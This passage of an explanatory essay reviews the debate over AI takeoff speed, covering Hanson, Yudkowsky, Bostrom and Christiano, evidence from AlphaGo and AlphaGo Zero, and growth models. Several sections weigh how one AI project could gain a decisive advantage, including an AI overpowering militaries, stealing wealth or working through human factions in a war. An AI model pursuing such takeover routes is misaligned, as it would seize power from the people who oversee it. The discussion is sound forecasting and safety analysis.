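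In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano estimated how large the advantage would have to be. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Its work would then be equivalent to $10 trillion of spending, about an eighth of world output in 2014. A team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain, but it would no longer be a small team.

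A participant objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could overpower the world's armies or steal wealth faster than the economy created it. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI seemed better suited to production than to war. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's. Bostrom had also considered that governments might monitor or take control of AI projects, though a small project designed to be secret would be hard to trace.

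Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, though he considered this unlikely. Hanson's objection is therefore compatible with one project winning after a sudden jump, but Bostrom would have to explain what would cause the jump.

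The group also looked for historical precedents. One participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had brought diseases and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo later answered that an AI could also work through human factions, perhaps by advising one side in a war. This explains well how a small force can win, but it doesn't answer Hanson, because the conquistadors' ships and weapons came from centuries of progress shared across many countries, and the men had not started out weak and improved themselves. Another participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Grace replied that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to do the same.

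### Many tools and small steps

Hanson's doubts rested on his view of intelligence, which he defined as an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He argued that brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, each good at a particular job, so there is no one place to improve intelligence. A system that was better at innovating in general would need better versions of thousands of modules, which he thought was too much for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

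Yudkowsky had argued in 2011 that human mental abilities share a strong common factor, since people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Hanson replied that this pattern could have other causes, such as overall brain chemistry or people choosing partners of similar ability. In 2014 he added that tasks that draw on many modules would produce a common factor even if the modules varied independently. If there are 100 modules and each task depends equally on 50 of them, two tasks will typically share 25, which gives their scores a correlation of 0.5. The common factor is therefore weak evidence for a single quantity that a project could raise.

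The best reply is that Bostrom didn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a response to another critic of the book, explains that Bostrom cared about intelligence for its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future. In this sense intelligence resembles national output, which can grow tenfold even though no single machine produces it. This answers the complaint about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't explain how one project could improve so many abilities at once.

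A general method of learning could do this by producing the modules itself. Hanson anticipated this reply and said a project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Later evidence counts against his view. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes Hanson endorsing the plan behind Cyc, Lenat's store of hand-entered facts. Language models instead learned skills as different as translation and programming through one general method, training on large amounts of text. Hanson was right that they would need a great deal of content, but wrong about how they would get it. But several companies used the same method, so its generality did not give any one of them control of the world.

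Hanson also argued that most innovation consists of small improvements. He kept to this view when discussing the Go programs of 2016 and 2017, and according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he later said that, judging by citations, no field of academic research advances mainly in large steps. The strongest answer is in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, where he argued that an AI might make less intelligent improvements than human computer scientists but could make many more of them and use each one immediately in its search for the next. An optimizing compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, soon runs out of improvements when applied to itself. Yudkowsky guessed that an intelligence explosion would take much more than an improved compiler of this kind, but significantly less than a von Neumann who could think faster and pursue more lines of work at once. He admitted that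 this estimate mostly reflected ignorance.

The answer rebuts the idea that small steps must add up slowly, because a thousand improvements of 1% each compound to a gain of about 21,000-fold. It is weaker against Hanson's claim that innovations come from many different users and builders, since it contains no reason to expect one project to find all thousand.

Hanson later put the argument in terms of rare conditions. A passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) lists three that it calls "each quite rare": very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long. A reader replied that an ability to self-improve would tend to bring the first two together. This could make the combination of all three considerably more likely. If each condition had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three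 would occur together once in a thousand cases. If instead half of all lumpy advances were also broad, they would occur together once in two hundred.

### What the history of growth can show

Hanson wrote *Foom Debate, Again* in February 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared, to answer Yudkowsky's complaint that he treated farming and industry as the "one true analogy" for AI. Hanson replied that he used earlier jumps in growth as a starting estimate, and that no law required the next one to resemble them. He counted only three such jumps, although dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone. An AI's ability to redesign minds would be a new factor, but he saw no reason in what economists know about growth to expect it to cause a fourth, local jump. He also thought that all three jumps came mainly from better ways to share innovations, which fits poorly with a scenario in which the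 winner shares nothing.

A similar argument applies to firms. *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discussed the idea that firms are already "superintelligences" and improve only slowly. If self-improvement alone could take a firm or nation from tiny to dominant, one would expect it to have happened, and Hanson knew of no case.

When Grace asked why intelligence should explode if financial investment grows steadily, a participant answered that improving one's own cognitive architecture is an entirely new field of investment. He added that modern growth looks steady to the people living through it but would look explosive to a premodern society. His answer weakens the comparison with firms, but it doesn't show that the new investment would produce large gains, or that one project would keep those gains to itself.

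*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later reply, objects to extrapolating from past growth, much as Yudkowsky had. It argues that a prediction of whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction should rest mainly on the known properties of the bomb and its effects. That approach is good where people understand the mechanism, but nobody had a comparably reliable model of a self-improving AI in 2013, so it was reasonable to give past growth some weight. How much weight is hard to determine. Three jumps among sixty factors would suggest odds of one in twenty, while counting only changes to the designer itself leaves almost no cases to work with.

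### Resources waiting to be used

Bostrom gave another reason to expect a jump. An AI might reach human level with large resources still unused, and could then quickly read the internet or buy much more hardware. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why it wouldn't already have done so as a less capable system learning to read. This was a good objection, and it fits language models well, since they train on much of the internet's text long before they match people at most work. Someone else suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources. The same participant conceded that one would then have to explain why the ability appears so suddenly.

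Another member estimated that developers could run an AI on a thousand times more hardware and make its software a thousand times more efficient, for a millionfold gain within two years. The reply was again that developers would probably have done much of this optimisation earlier. Only an unexpected breakthrough on a cheap, badly optimised system would leave the full millionfold gain available.

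The group found Bostrom's argument about design effort incomplete too. Effort would probably increase once people became interested in a project, but this happens to many projects that never come to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom's chart also showed humanity's abilities as a horizontal line. If people and competing projects improved during the takeoff, the crossover, where an AI contributes more to its own progress than the outside world does, would come later. An AI could then become superintelligent by 2014 standards before reaching it.

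One participant argued from computer science that many useful problems, such as finding the best possible order for a set of tasks, seem to require time that grows exponentially with their size. If each additional task doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more tasks in the same time. But people rarely need the best possible schedule, and the participant acknowledged that general-purpose programs had become very successful on many such problems. The argument makes unlimited problem-solving ability less plausible, though an AI would only need to do better than its rivals.

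### Self-improvement or trade

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* turned part of Hanson's objection into a model. A project gains from isolation only if self-improvement is the fastest way to progress, but it might progress faster by selling services and buying what it needs. In the model, an AI's intelligence depends on software S, which it must improve itself, and hardware H, which it can buy with its earnings. They combine as S^α × H^β, where α and β measure how much each contributes. To gain intelligence as fast as possible, the AI should spend a fraction α/(α + β) of its effort on improving software and the rest on earning money. If α and β are equal, it should spend half its effort on each, even if hardware becomes cheaper.

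When intelligence equals S^α × H^β, whether the AI's growth accelerates depends on the sum α + β, not on how the AI splits its effort. The threshold is again 1, with growth accelerating if the sum is larger and slowing in percentage terms if it is smaller. The AI spends three quarters of its effort on its own software both when α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 and when α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, but its growth accelerates in the first case and slows in the second. A project can therefore work mostly on private improvements without having an intelligence explosion.

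*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Cycle length also affects how much Bostrom's gap matters, since a six-month lead allows 26 cycles of improvement if each takes a week, but only half a cycle if each takes a year.

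Whether one project wins in Hoffman's model depends largely on secrecy. If developers share or license their algorithms, others can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If they keep their algorithms secret, the leader may at some point have a substantial advantage over its nearest rival. Hoffman assumed that an AI could buy hardware but not better algorithms, which makes such an advantage more likely. Real projects fall between these two cases, because researchers publish some ideas and take others with them when they change employers.

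## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as evidence, 2016 to 2017

Hanson had never seen one reasonable AI architecture do hugely better than another, but a possible example soon appeared in the game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Searching many moves ahead had been enough to beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Go has far more legal moves, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who is ahead. The best other programs still played at amateur level when AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015. Two years later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was far stronger than any human player.

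### How the programs worked

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Its policy network estimated how likely an expert was to choose each move, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network on human games, then improved it through self-play, and trained the value network to predict the winners of self-play games. During a match, the search explored possible continuations, using the policy network to focus on promising moves. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and quick simulated games.

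AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced that October, started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A single network takes a position and outputs move probabilities p and a predicted result v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The search tries 1,600 continuations with the network's guidance and produces better move probabilities π. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

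(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term falls as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second falls as its move probabilities approach those of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives the Elo ratings that Silver and colleagues report, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. (GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

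| Version | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Result against humans | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | None | 5,185 |

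The World Economic Forum (2017) put the Elo rating of the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero needed four TPUs to play a game, but far more to train. Each move in self-play took about 0.4 seconds, so at 200 moves a game, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about twelve years to finish 4.9 million games. DeepMind would have needed something like 1,500 such machines to finish them in three days.

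### The exchange of 2016

When DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that it was a sign AGI might be close. He had not thought the same of chess programs or robotic cars. Strong Go players rely heavily on intuition, and a neural network had now learned something similar. DeepMind had already trained a single network design to play many different Atari games. He suspected these methods captured something of what makes human learning general. He also put the result at least a decade ahead of the trend and took it as proof that a new algorithm can produce a jump without any self-improvement.

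AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee in March, and Yudkowsky suggested that it was probably superhuman with bugs. A reader of Hanson's blog thought it was just somewhat better than Lee. A score of 4–1 corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, though five games leave a wide margin of error. DeepMind later rated the March version at 3,739, which is close to the best humans, so the reader was probably right about that version.

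Yudkowsky said progress in Go had confirmed his side of the foom debate. Hanson answered that a small, secretive team can often make a large advance in a single product. A nation makes thousands of products, so no single innovation changes its output much, and it grows more steadily than its firms do. He expected broadly capable software to advance more like a nation than like a single product. On this view, AlphaGo was an impressive product, and the open question was how much AGI would differ from other broad software.

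This stems from Hanson's modular view of the mind, according to notes of an April 2016 conversation with him published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016). The more modules a task uses, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them. If a task runs through 50 equally slow modules, making one of them instantaneous saves 2% of the time. A Go program has only a few parts, so improving one can transform the whole program.

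### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a better example. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he first pointed out that DeepMind had discarded the Go openings and tactics people had developed over centuries and got a stronger player. In Hanson's account, accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many fields at once. Yudkowsky thought the result supported his earlier remark that "our accumulated skills are crap".

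DeepMind tested fairly directly whether human knowledge was needed by training a network of the same design to imitate expert moves. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Human knowledge was therefore dispensable, but most of the improvement after AlphaGo Lee came while DeepMind was still using it. AlphaGo Master, which used human games and handcrafted features, gained 1,119 rating points over AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added only another 327.

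AlphaGo Zero also had to accumulate knowledge of its own. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences before it began to play new ones more often. This took millions of games, and Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games too. The result fits Yudkowsky's 2011 argument that a general method might acquire content faster than people do. But experience is unusually easy to get in Go, because a computer can play a game in a minute or two and determine the winner with certainty.

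Yudkowsky next pointed to the simplicity of the design. Hanson expected AI to need many specialised components from many companies, whereas AlphaGo Zero used one network and one search. Silver and colleagues measured what the design contributed by training four networks on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, partly because it saved computation but mainly because choosing moves and evaluating positions both benefited from a shared representation of the board. This result fits poorly with a modular view of intelligence, since removing a boundary between modules made the program much stronger.

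Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, but nobody thinks this brings them close to AGI. People still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool. He had never claimed that the existing set was complete. For evidence about AGI, he wanted to look at how complex the most broadly capable systems are, and the human brain was the best example available.

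This position is coherent, but it gives too little weight to how often neural networks kept working. One of Hanson's readers counted AlphaGo Zero as their third or fourth success, after image recognition and Atari. Another said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported that a similar program, AlphaZero, had reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of training. Before the match with Lee, Brundage (2016) had said in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that success through self-play alone, or in other games, should raise estimates of how general these techniques were, and both had now happened. He had also distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from methods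 for building general systems. AlphaZero still belonged to the first category, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

Yudkowsky's third piece of evidence was that one laboratory had pulled ahead. He argued that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, Google's chips or DeepMind's own expertise must have given DeepMind an advantage that the wider market could not supply. DeepMind's lead was real, but it had borrowed a good deal from others, including the residual network, which Microsoft researchers had published. Brundage notes that before DeepMind's announcement, a Facebook program using neural networks had reached amateur 5 dan, and a version of the established program Zen was briefly ranked 7 dan. (Amateur dan ranks rise from 1 to about 7.) According to the essayist Karlsson, the open-source program Leela Zero appeared about 18 months after AlphaGo.

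A reader of Hanson's blog had made a related point in 2016. If AlphaGo designed houses instead of playing Go, its owner could charge no more than it would cost a customer to build a rival, which would probably be fairly cheap because DeepMind's team was small. A cheap breakthrough makes a sudden advance easier but a lasting monopoly harder. AlphaGo would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view if DeepMind had kept its methods secret and still nobody had caught up.

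Yudkowsky also emphasised that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human in about two years. His 2008 argument had relied on self-improvement, but in Go a better and simpler design had been enough for rapid progress. Hanson answered that AI had often advanced quickly in narrow domains while average progress across all domains remained slow. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

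Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system and replied that humans still took centuries to learn it. He said that if Hanson now wanted to rely on the real world containing facts that are hard to learn, Hanson should state that assumption explicitly, so that people could watch for evidence against it. The request was fair, but Go differs measurably from most work. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, which let it simulate the consequences of any move perfectly. Without the search that depends on those simulations, its network had a rating of 3,055, below AlphaGo Fan, while the full program reached 5,185. Managers and biologists have no comparable simulator. DeepMind weakened this objection in 2019 with MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of moves without being given the rules. MuZero's 2021 descendant, EfficientZero, needed far less practice on Atari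 games.

### How far ahead of the trend

AI Impacts measures a jump in technology by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For Go, the size of the jump depends heavily on the measure of progress. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) reports that programs passed beginner level before 1987 and reached superhuman play in 2017, so they took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Yudkowsky's two years cover only the last part of that period.

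Before AlphaGo, forecasters who extended the trend disagreed about when programs would beat the best human players. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita predicted superhuman Go within four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that programs were gaining about one amateur dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Much of this difference depends on how far the champion is above a strong amateur. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, counts each professional grade as a third of an amateur one, which puts the top professionals at the equivalent of amateur 9 dan. If programs reached amateur 4 or 5 dan in 2012 and gained a grade each year, they would reach that level in 2016 or 2017, which fits the date of AlphaGo's victory over Lee.

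Brundage thought AlphaGo's reported performance came perhaps a few years early, but wanted to adjust for the resources behind it. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. With 48 CPUs (ordinary processors) and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly better than the leading older programs, and its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Hardware alone raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Constantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, concluded that exponential growth in hardware produced roughly linear growth in Elo, so further progress would require better algorithms too. AlphaGo Zero then provided better algorithms, using a twelfth as many TPUs in play as AlphaGo Lee and no human data. Brundage's adjustments therefore explain much less of its lead, although the resources used to train it still matter.

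In September 2021 Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed the numbers again. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind's best program was about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated using Elo points. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the best DeepMind system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and something more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences, which left seven to nine. His final estimate was about ten. The result is sensitive to the earlier rate, since a gain of 300 points a year would give less than six years before any subtractions.

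Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's initial use of stones, the handicap unit in Go, as the measure. He worried that someone could search through possible measures in hindsight until one made the surprise disappear. Christiano answered that his graph of the trend dated from 2014 and that he was using a stone only as a fixed number of Elo points. He accepted that switching to Elo made the jump larger, so the worry about hindsight doesn't apply to his final figure.

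Christiano attributed the jump to the fact that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, so a serious effort could quickly overtake the field. By contrast, he expected many firms to be competing to build AGI. Chess, where developers had worked harder for longer, is consistent with this explanation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records no jump equivalent to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018, and the notable jump, in 2008, was equivalent to four. Two games are a small sample, but the explanation does imply that jumps should become rarer as investment grows.

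Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from how little was new in AlphaGo. Issa Rice's wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that earlier AI systems may contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights without having 95% of the later system's ability. The page also raises the question of whether progress was abrupt inside DeepMind as well. The published versions gained 2,041 points in two years, about five times Christiano's earlier rate, but the gain was spread over several steps. DeepMind's engineers may have seen a steep climb, while outsiders saw a few sudden announcements.

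### How much the result should have changed minds

A surprising result favours whichever view made it more probable, and a neutral reader should multiply the odds between two views by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that the truth lay even further from Hanson's position than his own did. That is possible, but his failure to predict AlphaGo also means that the result was fairly improbable under his own view. If, for illustration, its probability was 20% under Yudkowsky's view and 10% under Hanson's, a reader who started at even odds should have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky's.

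A ratio of about two seems reasonable for the question of whether a simple, general design can replace accumulated human knowledge. Hanson's view allowed for this in a narrow domain, but his long experience that architecture made little difference should have made gains of 600 points from one design change look unlikely. The ratio shouldn't be much higher, because people chose Go as evidence after seeing the result. If researchers follow 30 areas of AI, and each has a 5% chance of a ten-year jump in a given decade, the chance that at least one of them jumps is 79%. Yudkowsky said he had named Go as a warning sign beforehand, which would answer this objection, but he had done so in private conversation.

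The likelihood ratio should be close to one on whether a single project could overtake the whole world. Both men would have expected a well-funded laboratory to be able to dominate a board game, and Go gave DeepMind no way to improve its position in other industries. An AI takeover by a single project requires both a powerful design and a lead over everyone else, so the overall change is small. A reader who gave the powerful design a 50% chance, and the lead a 20% chance given that design, would have started at 10% for both. Raising the chance of the design to 67% brings the chance of both to about 13%.

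## Christiano's 2018 case for slow takeoff

AlphaGo Zero was evidence mainly against Hanson's view that a capable mind needs thousands of separately built parts. Four months after AlphaGo Zero, Christiano (2018) published *Takeoff speeds*, a case for gradual progress that did not rely on this view. He argued that AGI would probably arrive through a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm, not through a breakthrough in a small group. In the comments, he wrote that many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI would be messy and have many parts, were irrelevant to this conclusion and distracted from the best argument for it.

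Christiano also conceded far more to Yudkowsky than Hanson had. He expected an intelligence explosion and disputed only what the world would look like just before it. As he understood the fast view, that world would resemble 2018, except that one project would be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought weaker AI would have transformed the world by then.

Christiano said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect, sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. In a fast takeoff, the economy might still be growing at 3% a year in 2038, while in a slow one it might be growing at 30%. The comparison only works if superintelligence arrives at the same time in both cases, as Yudkowsky complained in 2021. If a slow takeoff also delays superintelligence, AI's large effects might come later than they would in a fast one.

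Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. The second is that this worse AGI would affect growth and military power almost as much as the better one. Christiano accepted a reader's summary of the argument, which was that AI designers have to balance qualities such as generality and speed, and the best combinations they can achieve are likely to improve gradually.

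The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is more doubtful. If an AI did 95% of the hours of work in a research job at negligible cost and people did the rest, the same staff could produce up to twenty times as much. An AI that makes one subtle mistake in every task is also only "slightly worse" than an AGI, but it may save no time if finding the mistake takes as long as doing the task by hand. Developers would much rather sell the first system, but they may not know how to build it.

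Christiano thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. That jump has a clear physical explanation, since splitting a kilogram of uranium releases millions of times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. He said he would be fairly convinced if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong. A commenter doubted that even nuclear weapons changed war abruptly. Some historians think firebombing, the naval blockade and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria did at least as much as the atomic bombs to make Japan surrender.

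### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano made his prediction measurable by specifying that world output would double over a four-year interval that ended before the first one-year doubling began. If the intervals could overlap, the prediction would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He later explained that he had set the threshold roughly where growth would break with any plausible historical precedent.

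Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows by 100%. The criterion therefore depends on how quickly growth accelerates between these rates. The following calculation is not Christiano's. Suppose the growth rate itself rises exponentially at rate r per year, and let g be the growth rate when the first one-year doubling begins. The logarithm of output then rises by g(e^r − 1)/r during that year, which must equal ln 2, and it rose by g(1 − e^(−4r))/r over the four years before. Takeoff is slow if the second quantity is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

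e^r + e^(−4r) ≤ 2.

This holds if the growth rate multiplies by less than about 1.93 a year, or doubles no faster than about every 13 months.

| Time for the growth rate to double | Growth of output in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.2-fold | Slow |
| 2 years | 3.5-fold | Slow |
| 1 year | 92% | Fast, narrowly |
| 6 months | 26% | Fast |

A slow takeoff in this sense can still be very quick. If the economic growth rate started doubling every two years from its present level, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin about nine years later. One reader thought "slow" was misleading because it suggested decades of living alongside human-level robots.

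Even growth that would reach infinity in finite time can count as slow under Christiano's criterion. Suppose output Y follows dY/dt = Y^a, the same form as the earlier equation for a self-improving system, with a above 1. This growth meets the criterion for every a up to 3. With a = 2, for example, output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano expected growth to accelerate in roughly this way, so he could accept an intelligence explosion and still call the takeoff slow.

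A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simpler model, in which AI can replace people completely and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output occurs when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces only about 1% as much as people. AI alone therefore almost doubles total output in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. Tripling each year is roughly the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI had added only about a third to human output.

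In both models, the prediction depends on how fast AI's contribution grows as well as on whether it grows smoothly, because a smooth curve can still fail the criterion if it is steep enough. Later critics also questioned whether world output was the right thing to measure.

### Arguments for a jump

Most of the essay examines reasons AI might skip the intermediate stage. Christiano quickly rejected the idea that people might build AGI as a side effect of other work, because he expected them to see it coming and invest heavily. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had never expected an accidental AGI either.

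Others thought AGI might depend on a "secret sauce", an insight without which a system does very little. Christiano replied that such cases seemed uncommon in the history of technology, and that successful AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked for good historical examples of such insights.

One reader suggested looking at algorithms. Researchers may use a method whose number of steps grows much faster than necessary until somebody finds a better one. If a method that takes n log n steps replaces one that takes n², a problem with a million items needs about 50,000 times fewer steps. Christiano said that one example with significant economic impact would change his view a bit, and that a common pattern would change it a lot. The reader knew of only one case, from unpublished research that was too specialised to be commercially useful. He explained that people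 have usually found nearly optimal methods for problems that many of them care about, so most large jumps occur on neglected problems. This fits Christiano's later explanation of AlphaGo, that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go.

Christiano asked for an insight that suddenly made a large practical difference. An AI safety reading group proposed matrix multiplication, according to notes in the 2019 discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*. Their example used four insights to cut a calculation from a decade to a year, then a day, then a second. Someone replied that Strassen's algorithm, the classic improvement on the textbook method, is slower for most matrices of reasonable size, including all those computers could multiply in the 1970s. Neither suggestion met Christiano's request.

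The argument from universality is that an AI's abilities might shoot up once it becomes universal, which in Christiano's sense means it could keep learning on its own and reach arbitrarily high ability given enough time. People tend to picture a weak AI as a human with a gradually shrinking handicap, and such a system would become universal only when it was already close to human in other ways. Christiano thought designers would build universal systems much earlier, while AI was still weak, because universality was valuable enough to justify higher costs or lower speed. He suspected that people could already build one in 2018, and that nobody did because it would be extremely slow and universality wasn't yet important to performance.

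The reading group thought most AI researchers would disagree with that last claim. They also pointed out that designers can trade speed for universality only if they know how to achieve universality, so Christiano's answer to this argument depends on his answer to the one about secret sauce.

Another participant in the 2019 discussion illustrated a threshold more concretely by imagining many copies of a 12-year-old's mind running on a computer, with 1,000 years of subjective time to study the entire internet. The participant thought these copies would probably produce no useful research, but copies of the same person at 19 just might. The older copies might plan better, divide up their work and distinguish good information from bad, and these abilities could reinforce one another. This makes a threshold for unsupervised work plausible. But a company could have adults supervise the 12-year-olds,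 so the copies' usefulness might rise much more gradually than their ability to work alone.

Understanding might also be discontinuous. Because every subject is connected to others, a system might jump from understanding very little to understanding almost everything. Christiano said he did not yet understand this argument and was not sure it had any merit. One reader, who often experienced understanding as a sudden click, was struck by this and became less convinced that takeoff would be continuous. However, if a system comes to understand a thousand topics at different times, its average performance still improves smoothly, so a jump would require it to start understanding many topics at once.

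Deployment time could also make AI's effect abrupt. Companies need years to adapt to today's AI, but a very powerful system might need almost no adaptation. Christiano answered that systems of intermediate power would take an intermediate time to deploy. This is true, but such systems also need to be deployed before better ones replace them. A system that takes two years to deploy will have little effect if a much better one, which takes a month, appears after one year. The reading group added that a developer might postpone deployment to keep its methods secret.

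Christiano answers the argument from recursive self-improvement in the same way. He argues that before an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. One reader still expected self-improvement to change the shape of the curve. Another replied that by the time a general AI decided to design better chips for itself, people would already be using less general systems to design them.

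This is a good reply if AI gradually joins a process that already works. In terms of Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, people and their tools are already above k = 1, because technology keeps improving, so AI can speed up progress without crossing a critical threshold. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that if an AI has to sustain its own improvement without much help from people, a small step from k = 0.99 to k = 1.01 could have enormous consequences.

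Scaling up training might also cause a jump, since an AI can go from useless to very strong during a single training run, as AlphaGo Zero did. Christiano thought the AI should be compared with the best system someone could have trained six months earlier. He argued that if a project can raise $X to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend $X/2 six months earlier to train one that could radically transform the world, because of the huge profits in the meantime.

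Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described a different kind of jump in a 2018 comment that *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* reprints. He agreed that AlphaZero's learning curve had no massive discontinuity, but said that DeepMind had taken AlphaGo's architecture apart and rebuilt it rather than just training it more, and that the new system learned along a much steeper curve. Soares expected some future systems to surpass all human knowledge within an afternoon, shortly after their developers got them working. Grace replied that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean a new system doing much better than the previous one, so a steep learning curve mattered only if it produced such a gap.

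Soares's point weakens the argument about money. Spending X/2 six months earlier would buy half as much training for an older design, which might be worth very little. Christiano would answer that many competitors would be improving the older designs in the meantime. They therefore disagree about how much of the progress in the final months comes from redesign.

Christiano also considered whether full automation could cause a jump. If machines do 99% of a process instantly and people do the remaining 1%, removing the people could make it enormously faster. He replied that by then people would be modestly improving the output rather than holding up the process. A firm that could make a slightly worse product without them could have done so earlier. This argument holds where firms are allowed to remove people, but a law requiring a human signature could preserve the bottleneck until it was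 repealed.

Christiano thought each of these factors was perfectly consistent with continuous growth, and concluded that none of them undermined his view. That conclusion is too strong, because doubtful arguments can add up. If six arguments each had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 47%. The arguments here overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but it could easily be higher than the chance for any one of them. Christiano did allow for a fast takeoff, giving it about one chance in three, as Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

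### Chimpanzees and humans

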